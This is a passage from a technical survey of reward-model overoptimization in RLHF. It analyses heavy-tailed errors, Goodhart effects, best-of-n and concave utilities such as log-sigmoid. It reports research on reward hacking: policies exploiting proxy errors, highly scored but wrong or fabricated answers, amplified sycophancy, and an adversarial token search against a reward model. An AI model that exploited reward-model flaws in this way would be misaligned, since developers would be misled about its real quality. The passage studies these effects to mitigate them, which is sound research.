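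Together these theorems show that bad policies with high scores and tiny divergences exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about developers who adjust beta to hold the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its normal answers, how often it produces a response with an extreme error, and how extreme those errors are. Once the average score is large, lowering the quality of normal answers reduces the score only slightly and leaves room within the divergence target for more extreme errors. They expect average quality to end up near the base level.

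Real scores also cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, because a model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts. What matters is whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

The construction fails if the reward is bounded or light-tailed, so it is one of the clearest arguments for a utility that levels off. The utility has to apply to each response's score, because the construction still works against a bounded function of the average score.

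### Selecting above an ever higher threshold

Kwa and colleagues also analyse a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only the responses that score at least t and then raises t. Theorem 5 says that average quality returns to E[V], its level before any selection, under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high value about twice as often as a single error does, as one would expect if one of the two is nearly always responsible. Lognormal errors and errors that follow a power law qualify.
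- High quality is sufficiently rarer than large error. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) has to go to zero.

The proof sorts the responses that pass the threshold t by their quality. Those with very low quality are rare because they need an even larger error to pass. Those whose quality alone almost reaches t are rare because V has the lighter tail. Those with fairly high quality and a fairly large error are rare for the same reason as the even splits above. That leaves responses of ordinary quality with an enormous error, and among these, higher quality barely raises the chance of passing. If P(X > t) is 1/t³ and the threshold is 100, a response of quality 1 is only 3% more likely to pass than one of quality 0. With standard normal error and a threshold of 6, the response of quality 1 is 290 times as likely to pass.

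The conclusion is close to what Dawid and O'Hagan studied, but it uses a threshold where they used an exact observation. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier forum post with the proofs, cites many similar results in a textbook on heavy tails but says its authors had not come across the ones it proves.

Theorem 6 covers errors X whose tail falls faster than any exponential, meaning that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero. If such errors are independent of quality V and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the threshold grows without limit. Theorem 4, the result on light-tailed errors mentioned earlier, gives the same result for KL-penalized training. When both tails fall faster than any exponential, this follows from the training factor exp(U/beta), which equals exp(V/beta) × exp(X/beta). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the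 distribution of V. Quality therefore ends up where it would have been if the developer had trained on V itself with the same beta.

This is a problem for the idea that rare large errors explain overoptimization. In the example with 5% gross errors, raising a threshold lowers average quality from 1.05 to 0.12, but lowering beta never reduces average quality. In the exact solution, the gross errors only mean that each gain in quality requires far more divergence. Yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is dependence between error and quality, although they allow that Gao and colleagues' models may have had heavier tails.

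The errors in the same example satisfy the condition of Theorem 6, so average quality must eventually recover as the threshold rises. But it returns to 1 only at a threshold of about 100, a score that the base policy exceeds less than once in a trillion trillion responses. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance, because the shape of the error distribution over scores that training can reach matters more than whether the distribution is light-tailed.

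### When errors depend on quality

Theorems 4 to 6 all assume that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to show that the results can fail without this assumption. Let quality, V, follow a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and a variance of 4 when V lies between -1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. At every level of quality, the error averages zero and has a light tail, but its variance depends on quality.

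Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from mediocre responses, because only those have errors that can raise their scores. A response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 0.88, and one that scores 6 has 0.38. If the error had a variance of 4 for all responses, a score of 6 would mean an expected quality of 1.2. The limit of expected quality in this counterexample is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because responses near the upper edge of the noisy range need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, quality stops growing with the score, which is enough to refute the weaker assumption.

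The counterexample is unsettling because it removes errors from the best and worst responses without adding any. When independent errors are harmless, it is partly because they overrate excellent responses as much as mediocre ones. A reward model that scored excellent responses accurately and mediocre ones erratically would lose that protection.

Independence is also doubtful for a more basic reason, which is that under extremal Goodhart the proxy may be unrelated to quality, or even opposed to it, on the responses that strong optimization finds. An expert reader can usually tell a sound research plan from a poor one, but if the plan's author is better at manipulating readers than at research, the reader's approval may be a bad sign. A fixed noise distribution cannot describe errors that appear only when responses are optimized for the proxy score.

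Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When quality and error are jointly normal and correlated, they find that stronger selection still raises quality, provided that quality varies more than error. The formula for the slope of g in the normal case shows why they need the proviso:

slope = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

A negative covariance between quality and error can outweigh Var(V) only if error has the larger variance. For example, with Var(V) = 1, an error variance of 4 and a correlation of -0.8, the slope is -0.33, so a higher score predicts lower quality at the bottom of the scale as well as the top.

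Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which strong selection drives quality to its minimum, whereas in Theorem 5 quality only returned to the average. Quality can fall below average in the earlier example too if the gross errors still affect 5% of responses but all of these are bad answers with a quality of -2, perhaps because they fabricate evidence that the reward model scores highly. Expected quality is then 0.99 at a score of 4, -0.88 at 5 and -1.89 at 6.

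In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from recent formal results that this kind of collapse is plausibly the default under strong optimization. They reason that developers cannot show that their errors meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and cannot tell in advance where quality will start to fall. They are right about the second point, because the fall in these examples begins at scores where the base policy provides little data. But the first point doesn't establish that collapse is the default. A constructed example proves that a collapse is possible, and being unable to rule it out is little evidence of how often it happens.

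### Why best-of-n is less exposed

The policies in Theorem 1 work by making a few responses much more likely, by a factor of ten million in the numerical example with t at 1,000. Best-of-n can increase a response's probability by a factor of n at most, because a response can win only if it is among the n drafts.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers scores with sub-Weibull tails, for which the chance of a value beyond t is at most 2 × exp(-(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. A θ of 2 corresponds to tails like the normal distribution's and a θ of 1 to exponential tails, while values below 1 allow heavy tails. For large n, the average score of the highest-scoring of n drafts is at most on the order of (log n)^(1/θ). With θ at one half, going from 64 drafts to 10,000 raises (log n)² from 17 to 85. This bound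 grows faster than the one for normal tails, but it is still far below the unlimited scores that a heavy tail permits at almost no KL divergence.

This bound on the proxy score shows that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem, in which the score grows without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. The bound does not apply to true quality, so the winner may still be a poor response. In the example with 5% gross errors, 64 drafts were enough to make a gross error the likely winner.

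Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the KL divergence penalty in training with one based on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in probability more heavily. One of these measures is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π0(y) under the new policy. For the Theorem 1 policy, it is 11.5 nats when t is 1,000, compared with 0.15 for the KL divergence. When t is a million, it rises to 18.4 while the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. Under a limit on this measure, the best policy gives no probability to responses below some score and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. Each extra point above that score then adds a fixed amount to a response's weight instead of multiplying it. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, proxy and gold scores agreed better under this kind of penalty than under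 KL. A developer can therefore limit the influence of extreme scores without changing the utility.

### A utility that rises, flattens and then falls

When gross errors are rare, large and unrelated to quality, the ideal utility g rises, flattens, falls steeply and then levels out again, so it isn't concave everywhere. If the errors are symmetric, the same pattern appears in reverse at low scores, where a score of -6 is more likely to come from a gross error than from a terrible answer.

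A developer who insists on a utility that never decreases should flatten it well before g peaks. In the example with 5% gross errors, the best such curve follows g up to a score of about 2.2 and stays at 1.05 from there on, whatever the value of beta. The flat part has to match the average quality of all the responses it covers, including the gross errors at higher scores. The curve is also flat below -2.2 and almost straight in between, so most of its concavity comes from the bend at 2.2.

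The flattened curve loses little compared with g, and much less than the raw score does. With beta equal to 1, training on the raw score multiplies the probability of a response that scores 6, relative to one that scores 0, by 403. Training on the flattened curve multiplies it by 2.9, and training on g multiplies it by 1.1.

A developer can follow g down past its peak only by knowing where the peak is, which depends on how common gross errors are. If they affect 0.5% of responses instead of 5%, the peak moves from 3.6 to about 4.5, and the expected quality at a score of 5 rises from 0.61 to 1.90. A developer who had assumed the higher error rate would then mark down some of the best responses. Levelling off is more cautious, because a wrong guess then erases only the differences among high scores.

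That caution has a drawback when large errors occur mainly on bad answers. In the case where fabricated evidence caused the gross errors, responses scoring 6 had an expected quality of -1.89, far below the base policy's average. An increasing concave utility would still rank them at least as high as every honest answer with a lower score, because it never decreases as the score rises, even when the score is suspiciously high.

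## How reliable high scores are in measured reward models

The examples so far derived the expected-quality curve g from assumptions about how quality and error vary. For real reward models, researchers have instead measured the quality of high-scoring responses, using gold models, a stronger language model as judge, or tasks whose answers a program can check. Quality falls at high scores in some of these measurements and levels off or keeps rising in others.

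### The first overoptimization curves

In their gold-model experiments, Gao and colleagues optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and the base policy's average gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α - β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α - β × log d)

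The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β - 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could be optimized against further before the gold score fell.

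These formulas relate quality to divergence, whereas g relates quality to score. We can roughly convert between them because the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. Suppose the average proxy score equals d, and take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for illustration. Under best-of-n, the first point of average proxy score then adds 0.6 to the gold score, the second adds 0.2, and the third subtracts 0.2.

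Each point on that curve averages over many scores and prompts, so the curve isn't g itself. But best-of-n selects responses only by score, and more draws always push the winning scores up. If g never fell for any prompt, average quality couldn't fall either, so the decline under best-of-n implies that g fell at high scores for at least some prompts. The decline under reinforcement learning doesn't imply this, because training can also change the mix of responses that share a score.

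One question in the paper was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest out of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and -0.34 on the gold model. The highest out of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

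### More comparisons raise the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues found that more training data improved gold scores, but they found no clean law relating the two. Aouad and colleagues give one in their September 2026 revision. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy.

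The peak followed a + b × √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a formula in √M and 57.1% for one in M. A formula in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the √(log M) formula when the labels were noisy. The peak grows very slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

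The theory behind the formula treats gold scores as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a divergence of at most K, it bounds the gain in average gold score by

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the divergence limit grow with log(pM), so a developer with little data should stop early.

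This law does little to show whether g bends. Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable by constructing a proxy whose score is the best estimate of the gold score given the comparisons. Responses with a proxy score of u then have an average gold score of exactly u, so g is a straight line. The gain still stops growing, even though high scores are accurate on average, because limited data can identify only so many excellent responses.

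A check on the normality assumption is more suggestive. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of all 8,192 responses for each of four prompts, chosen without looking at the scores. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between -0.75 and -0.22. The earlier example of perfect responses minus flaws was skewed the same way, and its g was concave everywhere under normal error. The result favours a curve that flattens, though four prompts are few and the errors may not be normal.

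### Accuracy among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward model's accuracy among the best responses largely determines how training turns out. Their model assumes that true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The proxy score is a function f of quality that may scramble the order but leaves the overall distribution of scores uniform. Training with a KL penalty then gives an average quality of

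(integral of f⁻¹(u) × exp(u/beta) from 0 to 1) / (integral of exp(u/beta) from 0 to 1).

In this model, g is f⁻¹, since f⁻¹(u) is the quality of a response that scores u. The divergence doesn't depend on f, so a wrong ordering affects only the quality obtained. When beta is 0.1, the weight exp(u/beta) puts 63% of the trained policy's responses in the top tenth of scores. Average quality is 0.900 if the proxy orders everything correctly. Reversing the order within the top tenth lowers that average by 0.010, while doing the same within the bottom tenth lowers it by about a millionth.

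Errors at the top therefore matter far more, although the damage depends on how much of the top is wrong. *Chasing the Tail* describes a collapse in the win rate, which equals average quality in this model, as divergence grows. Under the formula, if only the top tenth is reversed, average quality peaks at about 0.925 and then declines towards 0.90. If the top half is reversed, average quality is 0.595 at a beta of 0.1 and approaches 0.5 as beta falls. The paper also calculates that a proxy that orders only the top 10% correctly comes close to the ideal result at moderate divergence.

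The experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a given prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, a smaller model checked each response against them, and the score was the share of the total weight that the response earned. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pairs from a wider set of strong models. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one met.

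GPT-4.1 also served as the judge of true quality. The table shows how often the rubrics picked the same response as the judge on 1,000 prompts, and how often a model trained on each kind of rubric beat a fixed opponent on health questions.

| Rubrics | Agreement, high-reward pairs | Agreement, low-reward pairs | Win rate after training (health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
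| Refined with 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

In longer training runs, win rates peaked early and then dropped quickly under the unrefined rubrics, but held up much longer under rubrics refined with several diverse pairs. This fits the theory. The last two rows are an imperfect fit, because the diverse pairs gave the best trained model despite slightly lower agreement on high-reward pairs. However, the 1.3-point difference in agreement could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence against the theory.

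Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted every tie as a disagreement, so an agreement rate of 40.3% does not necessarily mean the rubrics did worse than chance. Suppose a rubric is right 70% of the time when it scores two responses differently. Ties on 5% of the low-reward pairs and 42% of the high-reward pairs would then roughly produce both figures in the first row. Rubrics easily produce ties among the best responses, because a response that meets every criterion cannot score any higher. If ties are the main cause, the rubric scores are already flat among the best responses before anyone applies a concave utility.

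### Larger errors or closer responses

Low agreement among strong responses has two possible explanations. The reward model may make larger errors on them, or the responses may be so close in quality that ordinary errors are enough to reverse their order. If quality and error are independent and normal, a proxy picks the better of two responses with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. The table starts from a case where both have a standard deviation of 1. It then either halves the spread of quality or doubles the spread of error. The last column shows how much average quality someone loses by choosing the higher-scoring of two responses instead of the truly better one.

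| Case | Picks the better response | Quality added by an extra point | Quality lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | 75% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Quality half as spread out | 65% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Errors twice as large | 65% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

We cannot use agreement rates to distinguish the last two cases, larger errors and closer responses. Both make an extra point worth less, so the distinction hardly matters for choosing a utility, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to improve the reward model. A better reward model could recover much of the lost quality if errors are larger, but less if the responses are close in quality, because choosing the wrong one then loses little.

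The rubric results suggest that both explanations apply. Refinement with four great pairs raised agreement by 8.9 points on the high-reward pairs but only 2.7 on the low-reward ones, so the original rubrics were missing real differences between strong answers. But the refined rubrics were still far less accurate on the high-reward pairs, which might be because those answers differ less. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from its base version, Qwen3-8B-Base, so the comparison does not show how g changes from low to high scores for either model.

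### Quality by score rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure the top of the curve more directly. They sort the responses to each prompt by score and calculate the average true quality at each rank, where a rank of 0.99 means that 99% of the responses score lower. This gives g as a function of rank instead of score. The curve is the same for the raw score, ten times the score or its exponential, because increasing transformations preserve order.

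Ranks can therefore show that quality falls or stays flat as scores rise, because rescaling the scores without reordering them changes neither pattern. They cannot show most other kinds of curvature. For example, if quality is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at three successive ranks, g is straight if the scores are 0, 1 and 2 but concave if they are 0, 1 and 4.

The rank curve also exactly determines the average quality of the best-of-n winner. A response at rank u wins if the other n - 1 draws all rank below it, which happens with probability u^(n-1). The winner's average quality is therefore the average of the rank curve with weights n × u^(n-1). With 64 draws, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of ranks. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can remove turns in the rank curve but never adds any, so quality can decline as n grows only if the curve itself turns down.

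Gui and colleagues' largest test used public data with 32 responses per prompt and 13 learned reward models. The five tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multi-subject exam questions, short Python programs and following formatting instructions. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average for the prompt. The top four were less accurate than average in six combinations, all on the Python task.

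Only some of those six are failures at the high end. Four of the reward models ranked a correct program above an incorrect one less than half the time, so they were unreliable at every score. With these four, best-of-n did worse from the start than a single random draw. The other two improved slightly with two draws and then declined. Only Eurus-RM-7B's decline was statistically clear, a loss of 5.9 percentage points of accuracy between 2 and 32 draws. The incorrect programs with top scores tended to look polished, as they were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to contain valid code and a documentation string.

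A reward model could also be reliable on one language model's responses and unreliable on another's. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 percentage points more accurate than average, while among programs by Claude 3 Haiku they were 12.7 points less accurate. A developer who measures g on one model's responses cannot assume it holds for another's.

A second experiment extended the curve by drawing 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. Gui and colleagues scored them with four reward models. In seven of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set, accuracy peaked somewhere between 12 and 160 draws and was at most 0.7 percentage points lower at 256, a drop that could be chance. This is the best evidence here that g levels off, because a flat curve over ranks is also flat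 over scores, but it doesn't show why. The reward models may have stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or their top-ranked answers may have been right wherever the language model could solve the problem at all.

The one clear decline in accuracy in this experiment came from changing the input. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given each answer to the competition problems as a lone user message, without the question, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and fell by 6.0 percentage points by 256 draws. The clear decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues restored the usual conversation format, with a placeholder instead of the question, so the unfamiliar format was probably an important part of the problem.

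To test whether an audit can predict such failures, Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half. They measured the top four responses on one half, chose a limit on n if those responses were worse than average, and tested the limit on the other half. A limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. The audit ranked a test where the limit helped above one where it didn't 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could be chance. The spread of the top scores alone did worse than guessing. In the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points. An audit with true labels can therefore detect unreliable high scores, but in these data a standard accuracy check would have detected them too.

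Audits of this kind do not cover scores too rare to appear in their samples. If the top 0.1% of responses by score were all wrong, the accuracy of best-of-32 would fall by at most 3.2 percentage points, but the highest-scoring of 5,000 responses would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for the heavy tails that their theorems require. One was built on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short responses sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat.

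They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and calculated Hill estimates. A Hill estimate takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the (k+1)th highest score. If the scores have a power-law tail, meaning the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t^a, the estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k. An estimate that never settles gives no sign of such a tail.

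The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier and a Hill estimate that stayed near 0.20 over part of the range. On the Llama responses, which matter more because they resemble a real base policy's output, Starling's scores had a longer tail on the low side and the Hill estimate did not settle. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores are consistent with light tails.

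Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also used a method developed for attacking language models to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of producing it was about exp(-1340). A policy that used it for 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of what happens with a heavy tail, where a tiny divergence is enough to produce an enormous score.

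These tests can't rule out rare gross errors. If one response in 100,000 received an absurdly high score, a sample of 16,000 would include no such response 85% of the time. The search might also miss these responses, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured only the score U. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but we can't determine g from them without quality labels.

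A separate experiment confirmed that heavy tails would be harmful if they existed. Kwa and colleagues treated one reward model's score as true quality and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a small language model to maximize the sum, which served as the proxy score, while adjusting the KL penalty towards a fixed target. The proxy score passed a billion, and the model's responses filled up with "the".

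Kwa and colleagues blame overoptimization on dependence between error and quality. They suggest this dependence may arise because policies optimized for high error activate features of the reward model that are associated with bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) provides some evidence of such dependence. It reports scores for 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more.

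When scores vary more among incorrect responses than among correct ones, g can fall even if both distributions are normal, as it did in the earlier case where only mediocre responses had errors. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A response is then correct 69% of the time at a score of 2, 37% at 4, and 12% at 5. Means and variances alone can't establish that real scores follow this pattern at the extremes, because the distributions may not be normal there. But the pattern would explain how a reward model with light-tailed scores could do well in ordinary comparisons and still fail among its highest scores.

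### Labels where scores are rare

To estimate g at the highest scores, a developer needs true labels for responses that the base policy hardly ever produces. Scoring takes little compute, so the developer can generate many responses and send only the highest-scoring ones to human experts. Finding one response in the top 0.1% takes about 1,000 draws. Estimating the share of acceptable responses in that range to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 labels, and so about 400,000 draws.

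Detecting a bend takes more labels than estimating a level, because the developer has to compare two successive steps:

(g(u + 1) - g(u)) - (g(u) - g(u - 1)) = g(u + 1) - 2 × g(u) + g(u - 1).

If the three estimates are independent and equally noisy, the variance of this quantity is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times that of a single estimate. The same precision therefore requires six times as many labels at each of the three scores, or about 7,000 in total. If g also differs between types of prompt, the developer needs about 7,000 labels for each type.

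The labels must also be more accurate than the reward model on the responses where the reward model is least reliable. A program can check a mathematical answer, but it can only mark the answer right or wrong. Quality on such tasks can't rise above a correct answer, so g flattens even when the reward model works well. For essays or medical advice, the judge has to tell excellent answers from good ones, and a gold model may make the same mistakes as the proxy. The developer also needs new labels during training, because training can change the mix of responses at each score.

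## Reading the score as the chance that an answer is acceptable

The previous two arguments depend on errors in the reward model, but a third would apply even if the error X were zero for every response. A Bradley–Terry score is a log-odds, so equal gains in score do not produce equal gains in probability. One extra point raises a response's chance of beating a rival from 50% to 73%, but if the chance is already 99%, an extra point raises it only to 99.6%. The second gain is worth far less to a developer who cares how often people will accept a response.

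The field's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls an item's score its "utility", although the model uses it only to predict which item wins. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, as a result, training on these scores rewards a small gain in a probability near 1 as much as a larger gain near 0.5.

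### Sampling from the good responses

Wang and colleagues derive a concave utility from an explicit goal. Suppose a judge would call any response either good or not good, and let p(y) be the chance that response y is good. The goal is a model that produces the base policy's good responses in their natural proportions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given that it is good is

π0(y) × p(y) / P(good),

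where P(good) is the share of all base responses that are good. One could sample from this distribution without any training by drawing responses from the base policy, showing each to a judge and discarding those that fail. A response with a 10% chance of passing would survive ten times as often as one with a 1% chance.

Wang and colleagues then add a setting for how strongly to favour good responses:

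π(y) is proportional to π0(y) × p(y)^(1/beta).

With beta at 1/2, for example, the exponent is 2, as if a response had to satisfy two independent judges.

KL-penalized training with a utility u makes π(y) proportional to π0(y) × exp(u(y)/beta). The two expressions match if exp(u/beta) equals p^(1/beta), which means that

u(y) = log p(y).

The last step is to get p from the reward model. If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, a reward model fitted to those labels would output the log-odds of being good, and p would be sigmoid(r). Comparisons contain no such labels, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives p = sigmoid(r - r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference response, and the utility is

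u = log sigmoid(r - r_ref).

### Maximizing the share of good responses

A developer might instead want as many good responses as possible for a given divergence from the base policy. The developer would then maximize the average of p minus the KL penalty, so the utility is p, which is sigmoid(r - r_ref). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue for maximizing this kind of average. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid of the score difference as the training reward.

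The sigmoid also follows from the rule that a developer should use expected quality as the utility. If good responses have a quality of 1 and all others 0, a response's expected quality is the chance that it is good. The earlier right-or-wrong example gave an S-shaped curve for the same reason, although the uncertainty there came from errors in the score rather than from disagreement among judges, as it does here.

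The table shows how much training multiplies a response's probability, relative to competing responses, when its chance of being good rises and beta is 1.

| Chance of being good | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 1.09 |
| 50% to 90% | 9.0 | 1.80 | 1.49 |
| 90% to 99% | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Near the top, the two transformations give similar results, which differ from the raw score by a factor of ten. Near the bottom, the log-sigmoid behaves almost like the raw score, while under the sigmoid a rise from 1% to 10% counts for as little as a rise from 90% to 99%. The sigmoid's factors are all small partly because it only ranges from 0 to 1, so a developer would normally pair it with a lower beta.

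To compare the two fairly, we can hold the divergence fixed. Suppose that a third of the base policy's responses have a 1% chance of being good, a third have a 50% chance and a third have a 99% chance. With beta at 1, the log-sigmoid produces a policy whose responses are good 82% of the time, at a divergence of 0.42 nats. The sigmoid reaches the same divergence with beta at about 0.36, and its responses are good 85% of the time. No policy with that divergence can do better, because the sigmoid maximizes the share of good responses. But 4.9% of its responses come from the third with a 1% chance of being good, compared with 0.7% under the log-sigmoid. So the log-sigmoid suits a developer who especially wants to avoid responses that almost everyone would reject, and the sigmoid suits one who counts every failure equally.

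### Responses below the reference

With p = sigmoid(r - r_ref), the slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 - p and the slope of the sigmoid is p × (1 - p). The log-sigmoid's slope falls as the score rises, so the curve is concave everywhere. The sigmoid's slope is largest at the reference and shrinks in both directions, so the curve is convex below the reference and concave above it. At 4 points below the reference, the slope is 0.98 for the log-sigmoid and 0.02 for the sigmoid. If every response to a hard prompt scores that low, small improvements in the responses barely increase the reward when training on the sigmoid.

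The log-sigmoid has the opposite weakness, because it has no lower limit. A lemma in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when scores are unbounded, responses that agree with the user can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score, because a few of them have extremely negative scores. Suppose that all responses that disagree score 0, while 90% of those that agree score 2 and 10% score -20. Agreeing wins 79% of comparisons, yet its average score is -0.2. The log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 also ranks agreement lower, at -2.11 against -0.69, whereas the sigmoid ranks it higher, at 0.79 against 0.50. The average and the log-sigmoid rank agreement lower only because of the score of -20, which means winning about one comparison in 500 million against a response that scores 0, a rate too low for any annotation project to measure.

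Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a related reason to want a bounded utility. If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite gap between their scores, and the optimal policy never produces the loser, however large the KL penalty. This can easily happen by chance in small samples. If 80% of judges prefer a response, all five judges in a sample will pick it 33% of the time. The log-sigmoid has the same problem with a response that never beats the reference. Under the sigmoid, the loser's relative probability falls by a factor of at most exp(1/beta), so increasing the penalty weight beta still limits how far the policy can move. In practice, reward models avoid infinite scores by fitting such data imperfectly, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider crucial to keeping the trained model close to the base policy.

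### Why a curved utility needs a reference

Training a reward model on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and this constant affects the result if a curved utility is applied to them. Suppose two responses score 1 and 3. Training on the raw scores with beta at 1 multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by 7.4, whatever the constant. If a developer instead applies the log-sigmoid directly to the scores, without a reference, the factor is 1.3. Adding 5 to both scores changes the factor to 1.002, and subtracting 5 changes it to 6.6. Using r - r_ref, where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, removes the constant because both scores contain it.

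The reference also determines where the curve bends. Suppose the base policy's scores for a prompt average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the factor from one extra point when beta is 1. Under the raw score, that factor would be 2.72 at every score.

| Reference score | Log-sigmoid, 0 to 1 | Log-sigmoid, 2 to 3 | Sigmoid, 0 to 1 | Sigmoid, 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 (too low) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
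| 1 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| 6 (too high) | 2.71 | 2.64 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

If the reference is too low, nearly every response already counts as good and training has little left to improve. If it is too high, the log-sigmoid becomes the raw score plus a constant and loses the flattening that was the reason to use it. The sigmoid is worse in this case because it becomes almost flat and its slope increases with the score. A developer who lowered beta in response would then be training on a utility in which gains count for more at higher scores.

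Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good response, is achievable by the model, and falls where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. Their default is the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores for the prompt. To estimate it, they sample 64 responses to each training prompt and use the scores to fit two models that predict the mean and standard deviation for any prompt. If the scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is the mean plus about 1.04 standard deviations. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference, since a polite refusal is harmless enough.

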